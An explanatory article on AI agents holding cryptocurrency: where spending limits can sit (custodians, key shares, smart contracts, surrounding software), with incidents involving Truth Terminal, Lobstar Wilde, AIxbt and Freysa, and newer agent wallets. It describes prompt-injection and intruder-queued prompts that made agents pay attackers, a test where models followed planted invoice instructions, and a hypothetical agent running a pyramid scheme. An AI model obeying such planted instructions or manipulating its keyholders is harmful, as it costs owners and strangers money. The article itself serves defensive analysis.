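# AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, and what can still limit their spending

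## How cryptocurrency is held and where a spending limit can sit

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as searching the web, running code and sending messages. Some agents can also pay for things. When an agent pays with ordinary money, a bank or card company stands between it and the payee. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call this position a chokepoint, where someone can refuse a payment or freeze an account. Cryptocurrency has no bank in the middle. Its units are entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and any person or program that can use the right secret number can move them. How far people can limit an agent's spending therefore depends on who holds that number, who can attach a rule to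 it, and who else can still stop a payment.

Bitcoin and ether, the best-known cryptocurrencies, have no issuer who could take them back. A stablecoin is issued by a company that pegs it to a currency, usually the dollar, and can often freeze it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), agents that buy services online pay mostly in stablecoins because their steady value makes prices predictable. A memecoin is a token with no business behind it, and its price depends on how much attention it gets. People trade all of these for one another or for ordinary money on exchanges, which are companies that also hold coins for many of their customers.

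### One payment from start to finish

A holder of cryptocurrency has a private key, the secret number that signs transactions, while the coins themselves stay on the ledger. On the Ethereum blockchain, the key is a random number 64 characters long, written with digits and the letters a to f. Software uses it to calculate a public key, and then uses the public key to calculate an address, which works like an account number. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the blockchain's developer documentation, explains that nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so the owner can share the address freely.

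No company takes part in any of this. Opening an Ethereum account of this kind costs nothing. *Chapter 4. Keys, Addresses, Wallets*, part of an O'Reilly handbook on Bitcoin, says that wallet software can generate keys "without reference to the blockchain or access to the Internet". Allen and colleagues point out that no one asks for a name or a passport. A program can do all this as easily as a person can, with no limit on how often. Developers usually give agents ready-made tools for handling wallets, but Marino and Juels think that an agent without them could write its own.

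*Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, gives the example of Bob sending Alice 1 ether. Bob's software writes a short instruction with Alice's address, the amount, the highest fee Bob will pay, and a running number that keeps the network from carrying out the same instruction twice. The software then signs the instruction by running a calculation on it and Bob's private key. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it against Bob's address. The software broadcasts the signed instruction to the network, where it waits in a pool until a validator, one of the participants who process transactions, includes it in a block. With the fees in the example, Bob's account drops by 1.0042 ether and Alice's rises by 1. The network later marks the block as "finalized", and after that only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

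Bob could be a bot. The documentation describes his kind of account as one "managed by a human", but no step in the process checks that he is human. The network checks the signature and the balance, and Alice does not have to agree to the transaction. One validator could leave the transaction out, but another can then include it.

Once the payment has settled, nobody can normally reverse it. A bank can often recall a transfer to the wrong person, and Marino and Juels treat the lack of such a remedy as one of the main dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency. They concede exceptions. Ethereum's participants have rolled back the ledger at least once, and some programs on the blockchain contain an escape hatch. Exchanges can stop coins that pass through them, and issuers can freeze stablecoins. None of these helps much with plain ether sent from one private address to another.

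A leaked key is no easier to fix than a mistaken payment. The holder cannot change the key as they could a password, and anyone with a copy can sign transactions, so the only remedy is to move the coins to a new address before the thief does.

### Four places for a limit

A spending limit is a rule that blocks spending above a set amount per payment or per period. An ordinary address has no such rule. Its key can authorize a payment of any size, up to the whole balance, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.

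A spending limit can come from a custodian, a company such as an exchange that holds the key for a customer. The agent sends the company a payment request, and the company signs the payment or declines to. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, written by staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains that custodians manage their customers' private keys and control access to them. The company therefore enforces the limit and can change it, while the owner controls it only as far as the company's terms allow. In exchange for this protection, the owner risks losing the coins if the custodian goes bankrupt or is hacked.

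A co-signer has less power, because it holds only part of the key. Cryptographic software can create a private key as separate shares, so that a set number of holders must take part in every signature and the whole key never exists in one place, even during signing. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes how to limit spending by giving one share to a service that checks each payment against a set of rules and refuses to sign any that break them. Whoever runs the service enforces the limit and can often change it without a blockchain transaction.

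The number of shares needed to sign matters as much as the rules do. Suppose the agent, the owner's phone and the checking service hold one share each, and any two can sign. The agent and the service sign routine payments together, but the agent and the phone can also sign a payment of any size, bypassing the service's limit. If the service holds one of only two shares and every payment needs both, nobody can bypass it, but nobody can pay while it is offline. Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, uses a two-share key for its agent wallets, with a default limit of 100 USDC a month.

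The limit can also sit on the blockchain itself, in a smart contract, which is a program that can hold coins and releases them only under its own rules. A contract's account has no private key to steal, and nobody can alter the contract's code once it is in place. Safe, a provider of such accounts, explains in its guide *Set up and use spending limits* that the people who can sign for the account name a spender, which may be a bot, and choose a token, an amount and the period after which the allowance resets. The spender can withdraw up to that amount without asking anyone. A larger payment needs the account's usual number of signatures.

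Here the network enforces the cap, since it will not process a withdrawal that the contract rejects, and only the account's signers can change the cap. This may take them a little time. Until they have signed and executed a new limit, the old one stays in force, and an agent that has gone wrong can spend whatever remains of its allowance. Owners who want tighter control can make the agent one of several signers. Safe suggests, for example, an account with three signers where two must approve each payment, so that the agent can never pay without a human.

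A contract executes its code exactly as written, including any oversights by its programmer. Algithami gives the example of a rule that lists which contracts an agent may deal with but not which of their functions it may use, which can leave the agent free to use a function nobody had considered. Ethereum has another gap because it now lets an ordinary account take on contract code, including spending rules, but the account's original private key keeps full control and can bypass all of those rules. In *EIP-7851*, Guo and Consigny (2024) propose a way to disable that key permanently.

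The remaining place for a limit is the software around the agent, which passes the model's decisions to the wallet. *AESP* (2026), a design for agent payments, puts eight checks there, including a cap per transaction, an overall budget, a time window and a list of approved addresses. If a payment fails any check, the software asks a person to approve it, and raising a limit requires biometric confirmation. Such rules are easy to write and adapt, but they are also the easiest to get around. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, also runs the program that enforces them and can remove them by editing it. An agent that can reach the key by another route can sign a payment without going through the checks. To rule this out, *AESP* assumes that the key stays inside a protected module.

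Before paying, an agent's software may check that the wallet holds enough money. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, the documentation of a company that runs wallets for businesses, warns that this check does not cap spending, because a wallet with enough money pays whatever price the merchant quotes. Fireblocks enforces its own caps on its side, outside the agent's code.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also recommends placing any hard limit as close to the wallet as possible. That seems right for any rule a program can check by comparing two numbers, but a cap can't determine whether an invoice is fraudulent. For such judgements, the paper recommends alarms for unusual behaviour and a human to turn to. Allen and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it starts to spend unusually fast. An owner can combine several of these measures, using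 a contract or co-signer to limit losses and software with looser rules to catch odd payments below the cap.

### What a spending limit leaves open

A spending limit applies only to a particular wallet, wherever the limit is enforced, and an agent may control other wallets or create a new one in a moment. A new wallet starts empty, but the agent may be able to fill it. Safe's limit caps how much of each token the spender can withdraw but doesn't restrict where the money goes. An agent with an allowance of $100 a day could send all of it to its own address and, after a month, have about $3,000 under no limit. A list of approved recipients would prevent this, but the agent could still give its customers the new address and have them pay it there.

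A spending limit also does not limit how much an agent can own. In the payment from Bob to Alice, only Bob signed. An ordinary address like Alice's cannot refuse incoming coins, because it is a ledger entry with no code that could reject them. Anyone who knows the address can add to its balance. A contract account is a partial exception, because incoming ether runs its code, which a programmer could write to reject the payment. If an agent's wallet has a cap of $100 a day and a stranger sends it tokens worth $1 million, the agent becomes a millionaire on paper but would need about 27 years to spend the money.

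A wallet's value can also rise without any transaction. If the price of a memecoin it holds rises a hundredfold, a daily cap that counts tokens, as Safe's does, lets through a hundred times as much value.

A balance that nobody can spend quickly can still be a risk, because the whole sum could become available if the signers raise the cap or an attacker finds a flaw in the contract. To keep an agent's holdings small, somebody has to move the surplus out, and they need a key or a contract that lets them do so.

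### Three arrangements called self-custody

Self-custody means holding the private key oneself instead of leaving it with a company. The SEC bulletin, plainly written with a person in mind, defines it as sole control over access to the key. For agents, people use the word to describe three quite different arrangements.

In the mildest arrangement, the owner holds the key and the agent has permission to spend up to a cap. Safe's allowance works this way. The agent may well have its own private key for signing withdrawals, but that key can spend only the allowance. Some accounts issue a "session key", which expires after a set time and works only for certain kinds of payment. If an attacker takes over the agent, the loss is limited to the cap, and the owner can revoke the permission without moving the rest of the money.

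If the agent's software can read the key to the entire balance, for instance because a developer saved it in a file on the agent's computer, anyone who can trick or hijack the agent can take everything. The operator can usually read the same file, so a person and a program both hold the coins, and nobody can tell from the ledger which of them signed. Any limit in the surrounding software works only if the agent doesn't bypass it. Algithami advises that an agent should never keep a long-lived key in its memory or files, and should instead send its requests to a separate signer that checks them.

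Finally, some agents have a key that no human can read. The agent's program generates the key inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The agent can spend only what that program allows, and people can change the limit later only if the program includes a way to do so.

Even this does not make an agent independent. Allen and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and a wallet gives it neither. The owner of the machine cannot spend the coins but can still switch the machine off. If no other copy of the key exists, nobody can then move the coins, though anyone can still see them at their address.

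## Truth Terminal: a bot's memecoin fortune held by people

In October 2024 a chatbot named Truth Terminal (some accounts call it Terminal of Truths) became known as the first AI agent millionaire. Strangers had sent tokens to an address it shared on the social network X, and the price of one of those tokens had risen sharply. But people held the private keys, so the bot could not spend any of the money unless one of them signed the transaction.

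### Where the money came from

Andy Ayrey built the bot. In a profile for The Information, Helm describes him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who likes to tinker with language models. He started from Llama 70B, a model anyone can download, and trained it further on his conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The account began posting in June 2024, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Many of its posts preached a mock religion based on an obscene old internet picture. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, Lazar (2024) identifies "memetic fitness", an idea's ability to spread, as a recurring theme.

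Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began chatting with the bot that summer. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes the bot's pitch for a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin, as a one-time grant, to an address the bot had posted. Ayrey confirmed it had arrived. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, an employee of the exchange Coinbase then offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet.

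Three months later, an anonymous account, not Ayrey or the bot, launched the token that made the fortune. The token, Goatseus Maximus or GOAT, launched on 10 October 2024, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, through Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. Even Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode that celebrates the bot's independence, credit an anonymous developer, although a story spread that an AI had launched its own currency. A user on X asked the bot for a Solana address to send some GOAT to, and the bot replied with one. It also endorsed the coin. Five days after the launch, GOAT's total market value (the price of one coin times the number in existence) was more than $225 million.

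GOAT reached $0.52 on 20 October, making the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth just over $1 million. Then someone spotted a spelling mistake in a post and took it as proof that a human was writing the bot's posts. BeInCrypto's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* reports that the price dropped by half in a day. It partly recovered after Ayrey explained that language models make typing errors too, and by 25 October it had reached $0.85. Evidently many buyers valued GOAT because they believed no person was behind the account, so everyone who owned it had a reason to play up the bot's independence.

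It also showed other people what an endorsement might be worth. Hundreds had already been promoting their own tokens to the bot for months, and some sent it a share. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes how strangers created a coin named SCOOP and gave the bot an allocation listed at more than $7 million. By January 2025 the wallet held over 500 memecoins with a combined listed value of $43 million, according to Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. More than $25 million of this was in a single token, BORI, also a gift.

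Estimates of the fortune's peak value vary, partly because prices moved by the hour and partly because reports differ on whose coins to count. The BBC has reported both about $50 million and more than $66 million. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT in his own wallet, also gifts, and Blockworks added his tokens to the bot's when it put the project's share of all GOAT at about 0.3%.

### Who could spend it

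Arkham (2024), a company that tracks blockchain wallets, captions a screenshot as the bot "creating a wallet". But ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that Ayrey said in October 2024 that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. He said he would leave the bot's holdings as they were until there was a transparent process for decisions. He also would not trade his own GOAT for the time being, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair.

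In the autumn of 2024, the limit on Truth Terminal's spending was a promise by its operator. The network would have carried out any payment he signed.

Having a person in this position protected the money from one kind of theft. Many users tried to get the bot to send them its coins by prompt injection, writing messages that a model treats as instructions. Lazar calls these attempts pointless, since the bot could act only through Ayrey. A successful attempt might have made the bot post an embarrassing promise to give someone the whole wallet, but only Ayrey could have sent the coins.

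The posts also went through Ayrey. He maintained that the bot wrote all of them and that he had not fed information into its prompts. But he approved what went out, filtered racist output and chose which messages the bot would answer. He described part of his method to Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, saying that the model produces branching continuations of a text and he follows the ones that seem new. Someone who works this way can strongly influence what an account posts without writing any of it. Nous Research, a group that wanted an agent with no human intermediary, cites Truth Terminal as an agent whose autonomy can't be proved, because a person has to copy its replies onto X. To solve this, Nous sealed an agent's password and private key in hardware.

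On 29 October 2024 someone hijacked Ayrey's X account and used it to promote a scam that took in about $400,000. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* gives the date as 28 October and reports that some people doubted the hijack happened. An X password can't sign transactions, so it would not have let the hijacker spend the bot's coins, but people moved them to new wallets anyway. A later attack hit a GOAT website that the bot had supposedly set up. The bot had needed Ayrey's two-factor login to register the address, and then needed a person to fix a technical fault with the registrar. Before anyone did, a hacker apparently took over the site and stole money from visitors.

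The arrangements later became more formal. TechCrunch reported that withdrawals from the bitcoin wallet needed a council's consent. Unless the network itself required the council's signatures, whoever had the key could still withdraw the bitcoin without that consent.

In January 2025, Ayrey announced that the legal entity he had promised was in place. It was a foundation called the Truth Collective, which would hold the wallets and the intellectual property. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) adds that he had assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the bot's agents and advocates, and as training data. In the version of his post that Odaily carried, he called the arrangement a short-term "guardianship" and said the final goal was a "sovereign, independent entity", subject only to its own expectations. In practice,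 the keys passed from one person to several, though who can legally own an agent's coins is a separate matter.

The people who could refuse a payment were also supposed to be on the bot's side, whereas a bank has no stake in what its customer wants to buy. The foundation's task was to shield the bot from interference and help it achieve its goals. By Ayrey's account, the foundation had enough capital to hire a team, give grants and buy processors for running AI models. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that he also spoke of supporting infrastructure for the bot's "self-improvement". The bot would not have needed to hold a key for any of this.

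Ayrey could also change the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked. Shutting it down would have left the money under human control.

### What $43 million in memecoins would buy

A wallet's listed value is the number of tokens in it multiplied by the latest price. That price may come from a sale of a few dollars' worth, and it is a poor guide to what a large holder would get by selling.

Many memecoins trade in a pool, a smart contract that holds reserves of the token and of something easier to spend, such as a dollar stablecoin. Anyone can put in one and take out the other. In a common design, the contract sets the price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant.

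Suppose a pool holds 2 million tokens and $2 million, so that one token costs $1. An agent has 10 million of the tokens, listed at $10 million, and sells them all. The pool now contains 12 million tokens. Before the sale the product of the reserves was 2 million times 2 million, or 4 trillion, and to keep it there the dollar reserve has to shrink to 4 trillion divided by 12 million, which is about $333,000. The agent receives the rest, about $1.67 million before fees. For a pool with R dollars on each side and tokens listed at V dollars, the payout is

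R × V / (R + V)

which here gives 2 × 10 / (2 + 10), in millions. The payout always stays below R, however large V is, because the pool cannot pay out dollars it does not have. The sale also pushes the price from $1 to under 3 cents, so anybody else who holds the token loses about 97% of its listed value.

The agent loses a much smaller share of the value on small sales. If it sells $100,000 worth of tokens, it gets about $95,000 and the price falls by 9%. It could pay ordinary bills this way for some time, but it could not make a very large purchase. Splitting a large sale into small ones does not avoid the price drop unless new buyers add dollars to the pool between sales. If the token trades in several pools and on exchanges, the agent can sell more for the same fall in price, because it can sell in all of them.

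BORI seems to have been near the bad end of this range. Vasileva judged that the tokens people had sent to the bot could not be sold without more or less killing the projects behind them. In the pool above, selling $25 million of BORI would have brought in $1.85 million, hardly more than selling $10 million did, though the real pool may have been larger or smaller. GOAT was easier to sell. In late October 2024, when the bot's share was listed at about $1.35 million, so many people were trading the coin that Lazar thought the bot could probably have sold its share and kept a good part of the value. Bitcoin's market is so large that selling Andreessen's $50,000 would not move the price.

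Listed value also overstates the givers' generosity. Someone who creates a billion tokens and sells a few at one cent each has made $10 million on paper. If they send a tenth of the tokens to a bot, the listed value of the bot's wallet rises by $1 million, but the giver has spent almost nothing.

The one big sale on record shows how carefully such tokens had to be sold. Truth Terminal had been the largest holder of Fartcoin, another memecoin that people had donated. In early January 2025, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to sell some of it without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for a private sale, away from any pool or exchange, and the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price. The sale went through around midday on 21 January. About 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet, and roughly 5.1 million, worth $7.4 million, remained.

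Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, puts the sale at $25 million. That is almost exactly the value of 15 million tokens at the price before the news, so it may be the listed value rather than what the buyer paid. Although the sale was private, Fartcoin fell after Ayrey announced it, by 13% in a day according to Amaral and 16% according to CoinGape. GOAT rose 16% because part of the proceeds had gone into it.

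Around the same time, an unidentified trader swapped 902,374 Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and many observers suspected a link to Truth Terminal. Those tokens plus the 1.93 million the bot had in October total 5 million, or 0.5% of all GOAT. Vasileva gives the same share for the bot's holding that January, which is consistent with a link but does not prove one.

The gap between listed and real value can cost the owner money. Lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their listed value. He would have had to pay the bill in ordinary money, partly by selling tokens whose price would have collapsed as he sold them.

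Over time, GOAT's price fell as it would have in a hurried sale. On 25 June 2026 it was $0.0123, and all the tokens together were worth $12.3 million, according to *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Trading Down 9.1% Over Last Week* (Edgeman, 2026). That price was more than 98% below the $0.85 of October 2024. The 1.93 million tokens that had made the bot a millionaire would have been worth about $24,000. If the foundation kept to its plan of holding GOAT for the long term, its roughly 5 million tokens were worth about $62,000.

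### Art project or warning

Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* calls the affair "AI-washing", which means making a crypto project look cleverer than it is by attributing it to an AI. It reports that no AI created or traded GOAT and that Ayrey controlled the funds. It says the same of ai16z, an investment fund that claimed an AI manager but was run by a man named Shaw. The fund fell from a peak of around $96 million to $37 million by the next day, after investors noticed that most of its assets were Shaw's own token. Protos had gone further in an earlier article, arguing that Andreessen knew he was simply giving money to a human. The blog amistrongeryet also took the viral story to be mostly about crypto.

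The sceptics are right about who controlled the money, and their best evidence is Ayrey's statement that he managed the wallet. He and a committee of people agreed the Fartcoin sale, and the jump in GOAT that January followed a post by him, not the bot.

Lazar accepts nearly all of this. He says outright that the case does not show AIs acting without people, but he still takes it seriously, as what Ayrey called "a shot across the bow", because of how the money arrived. Swarms of automated accounts on X were already looking for popular jokes and promoting coins based on them. One of these coins honoured Fi, another AI account, and an exchange between Fi and Truth Terminal helped set off the events that led to GOAT. People and trading programs then joined in. Nobody had decided that the bot should have a treasury, or how large it should be, but about seven months after its first post it had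 one listed at $43 million. All of it came from gifts and increases in their price, which spending limits do not restrict.

Even heavily discounted, that was a lot of money for a chatbot's operator to receive by accident. The same gifts would have arrived just as easily if the bot had had a different operator, or if its own software had held the key.

amistrongeryet also quotes, without endorsing it, the bolder claim that an AI persuaded people to hand it resources. Ayrey gave this some support when he told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, by "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", to act on its behalf. If this is true, a human veto is weaker than it looks, because an agent that can persuade the person who holds the key has less need to hold it itself. But Ayrey had his own reasons to help. His personal GOAT was listed at over $800,000 in October 2024, and the bot had brought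 his research a lot of attention. He also chose which of the model's outputs the public saw, including the posts that charmed Andreessen and the traders, and nobody tested how persuasive the model would have been without him.

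## Lobstar Wilde, AIxbt and Freysa: agents that paid out more than intended

A person had to sign any transaction that moved tokens out of Truth Terminal's wallet. Three other agents could pay without human approval, and all three sent large sums to strangers. Lobstar Wilde no longer had an accurate record of its holdings, AIxbt followed an intruder's instructions, and a player persuaded Freysa to pay.

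### Lobstar Wilde's tip

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that on 20 February 2026 he announced he had given the bot $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to make no mistakes. The bot's goal was to become a millionaire and post about its progress on X. Within hours, strangers had created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent the bot 5% of the tokens and arranged for it to collect fees from trades.

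The bot began regularly tipping people who begged from it on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post something mocking. That weekend, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR, then sent him all the LOBSTAR in its wallet, about 52 million tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) describes first suspecting an attack, then tracing the mistake to a crash. The model provider had rejected the bot's whole conversation because one message contained a tool name of more than 200 characters. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash started a new conversation and told the bot to catch up by reading the old one. The bot relearned its habit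 of tipping beggars but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. It checked its balance only after buying more, so it assumed the whole balance was the new purchase.

*AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) says instead that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many, which sounds like a misplaced decimal point. Pash's explanation fits better, because the transfer emptied the bot's LOBSTAR holding, and a misplaced decimal point would have done that only by coincidence. Reports also disagree about the intended tip. Marino and Juels put it at $100. According to ForkLog, the bot itself wrote that it had meant to send $4, though it may have confused dollars with SOL. Pash's figure of about $300 matches both the request and the earlier tips.

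The size of the loss depends on when the tokens are priced. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values them at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later, while Pash uses $450,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000, because his sale drove the price down.

The bot's software could sign payments by itself, and Pash describes no cap or approval step. In keeping with this, SolanaFloor reports that he had advised developers to shape an agent's motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. A cap of $500 per payment would have allowed the usual tips and blocked this one. A dollar cap requires a price for LOBSTAR, which was volatile, so a cap on the number of tokens would have been simpler. Requiring a second signature from Pash might also have worked, provided his screen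 showed the dollar value, because someone used to memecoins may not be alarmed by a request to send 52 million coins worth less than a cent each.

Sikder found no sign that anyone reversed the transfer. But the mistake made the bot famous, and people rushed to trade LOBSTAR. The trading fees went to the bot's wallet, which Pash says held over $300,000 by the end of the day, so some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Pash's account is detailed and unflattering to him, which makes it more believable, but it rests on records that only he had.

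### AIxbt's control panel

AIxbt posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggests that the attacker may have coaxed the bot with a series of social media posts and also taken over part of its operations. Marino and Juels describe the incident as command injection, an attack that makes a computer system run the attacker's commands.

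The operator, who goes by rxbt, gave a more specific account. According to Cryptonews' *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* (2025), someone broke into the agent's dashboard, the control panel its operators use, at 2 a.m. UTC. The intruder queued two prompts for the agent to transfer the money, and it did. The operator said that nobody had manipulated the AI and that its X account was safe.

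On this account, the attacker compromised the control panel, and the agent treated the intruder's orders as its operator's. The repairs are consistent with this, since the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and migrated keys. The operator did have a motive to defend the AI, whose token fell by more than 21% that day, and had published no technical breakdown when The Block reported the theft. But admitting to a badly protected control panel also reflects badly on the operator, and The Block gave no evidence for its own theory. If the operator is right, a model that was better at resisting persuasion might not have helped, because the instructions came through a channel the agent was supposed to obey.

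Who held the key is harder to establish. Cryptonews says the ether came from a "simulacrum wallet". FSInsight (2024) describes Simulacrum, a product from the company Empyreal that carries out blockchain transactions when users write posts, so they don't have to set up a wallet. If AIxbt used this product, its posts worked as payment orders and other software signed the transactions. The Block took the name to mean a simulation wallet for model portfolios, but the ether that left it was real. In either case, anyone who could put a prompt in the queue could spend the money.

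A cap on each payment would have slowed the thief but might not have saved much, because someone can queue fifty small transfers almost as easily as two large ones. AIxbt also needed a daily cap or a list of approved recipients. Requiring a second signature from a device outside the dashboard would have stopped both payments. If the operator could approve payments or raise the cap from the dashboard, the intruder could have too. The Block's report doesn't mention any recovery of the ether.

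### Freysa's prize pool

Freysa was built to be attacked. In November 2024 its developers put it in charge of a prize pool on Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, with instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to change its mind. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) sets out the rules. The first message cost $10 and each one after that cost 0.78% more, up to a maximum of $4,500, with 70% of the fees going into the pool. The price of message number n was therefore

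10 × 1.0078^(n − 1)

dollars, which doubles about every 89 messages. Early players could try their luck cheaply for a small prize, while later ones paid much more to compete for a larger one.

After 195 players had made 482 attempts, one of them won $47,316.05. The last message cost about $420 according to the formula, close to the $449.22 given in The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the game's public code, says the pool started at $3,000, so most of the prize came from the players. The winner did not have to return the money, since the rules promised the pool to whoever succeeded.

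A smart contract held the money and, according to Starlog, released the entire pool as soon as the model decided to pay, without a second signature or human review. The model had been instructed to assume that a financial team would act on its decision, but the payment was automatic.

Freysa refused 481 messages in a row but lost its whole pool to the next one, because every message put all of it at stake. Even with the same model, a cap on each payout would have helped. With a $400 cap, the winner would have spent $449.22 to get less than that back, and few people would have bothered. Most agents don't charge strangers for talking to them, so an attacker can keep trying for free. Those agents need a cap on total payments as well as on each one. A human co-signer would have kept Freysa's pool safe, but would also have removed any reason to play.

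### Better models and outside checks

Models have become harder to fool since 2024. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, on ten tasks with a cryptocurrency wallet. Six of the tasks contained planted instructions, such as an invoice with the attacker's address on it. Opus followed the planted instructions in one of the six. Haiku followed them in the same task and, by its own report, tried to follow them in two others before a safety filter blocked it.

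The trap that caught both models was a fake bridge, a service that claims to move coins from one blockchain to another. Both proposed to deposit money in it, but a list of approved addresses, enforced outside the model, blocked the payment. In a scripted version of the same attack, the researchers also had a language model judge the transaction, and it let the payment through. A second signature therefore adds little protection if the second signer can be fooled by the same story. Only twelve runs contained planted instructions, and the agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than in normal use.

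*APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest more like Freysa's, in which people tried to talk a payment agent into paying someone its policy didn't allow. Here, separate software had to authorize each payment. The hardest level offered a $5,000 prize, which nobody won in 853 attacks. That is a much better record than Freysa's, although many of the attempts may have been weak. Across all levels, an automatic classifier labelled more than two thirds of the 4,371 attacks as claims of authority or direct requests for a transfer.

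A list of approved recipients would not have suited Lobstar Wilde, because its act was giving money to strangers. It meant to pay the recipient and got only the amount wrong, so an agent like this needs a cap on how much it can send.

### Keeping the balance small

An operator could reply that a small balance is already a limit. An agent can't lose more than its wallet holds, whether through a memory failure, a stolen key or a clever message, and the owner doesn't have to write any rules. Exchanges protect their customers' coins in a similar way. White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, explains that they often keep large holdings in wallets not routinely connected to the internet and move smaller amounts to online wallets to pay withdrawals.

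Some people who build agents do the same. *Phil the self-improving trader*, a public software project, has an AI agent that bets on short-term prediction markets and rewrites its strategy after each result. It practises with simulated money around the clock. The developer also lets it bet real money, but only in small amounts and only on the kinds of bet that have done well so far. If the agent adopts a terrible strategy, the developer loses little money and learns from the failure.

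This is a sensible way to run an experiment, and it partly worked for Pash, since the tokens his bot gave away were a gift and not part of the $50,000 he had put in. But he controlled only his own deposit, and within days strangers' tokens had raised the wallet's listed value to several times that amount. Other people's payments likewise raised Freysa's pool from $3,000 to more than $47,000. Somebody has to keep moving the surplus out, as Pash could have done with the 52 million tokens when they arrived.

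Refills also weaken the limit. If a program tops up an agent's wallet to $100 every night, a thief who has the key can take $100 a day until somebody notices, so the total loss depends on how often anyone checks the account. A small balance also doesn't suit an agent that has to make large purchases. A company whose agent pays a $20,000 bill each month must at some point give the agent access to that money, and then needs a cap, a co-signer or a list of allowed recipients to protect it.

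None of the three agents was trying to get rich at its owner's expense, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether an agent would accumulate money and keep it. They do show how little time there is to correct a bad decision once the payment has gone out. The person who begged Lobstar Wilde for money had sold everything it sent within 15 minutes.

A small balance also protects only the owner. Marino and Juels imagine an operator telling an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The agent would need very little money to start the scheme, because the victims would supply the rest.

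## Agent wallets from Coinbase, Circle and MetaMask

The exchange Coinbase launched a wallet for AI agents with built-in spending limits nine days before Nik Pash announced that he had given Lobstar Wilde $50,000. Circle followed in May 2026, and MetaMask, which makes a widely used crypto wallet, followed in June. All three companies offer to keep the private key out of the agent's reach. The free toolkits that many developers use instead often leave the key on the agent's computer.

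### Toolkits that leave the key within reach

A toolkit gives a language model ready-made commands for sending and trading coins. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) dates Coinbase's toolkit, AgentKit, to 2024. Two other toolkits are ElizaOS, from the team behind the ai16z fund, and Solana Agent Kit, for agents on the Solana blockchain. With either of these, the developer usually puts a private key in a settings file on the agent's computer, and the toolkit reads the key when it starts. AgentKit can work this way too, or it can use a wallet whose key stays on Coinbase's servers.

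A key in a settings file is normally hidden from the model, which receives only the text that the surrounding program passes to it. To send 2 SOL, for example, the model writes a command and the program signs the payment. But many agents also have tools for reading files or running commands, which can open the settings file. Some developers run the whole toolkit inside a secure enclave to prevent this.

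None of the three toolkits caps spending by default, so an agent can spend its whole balance unless the developer sets a limit.

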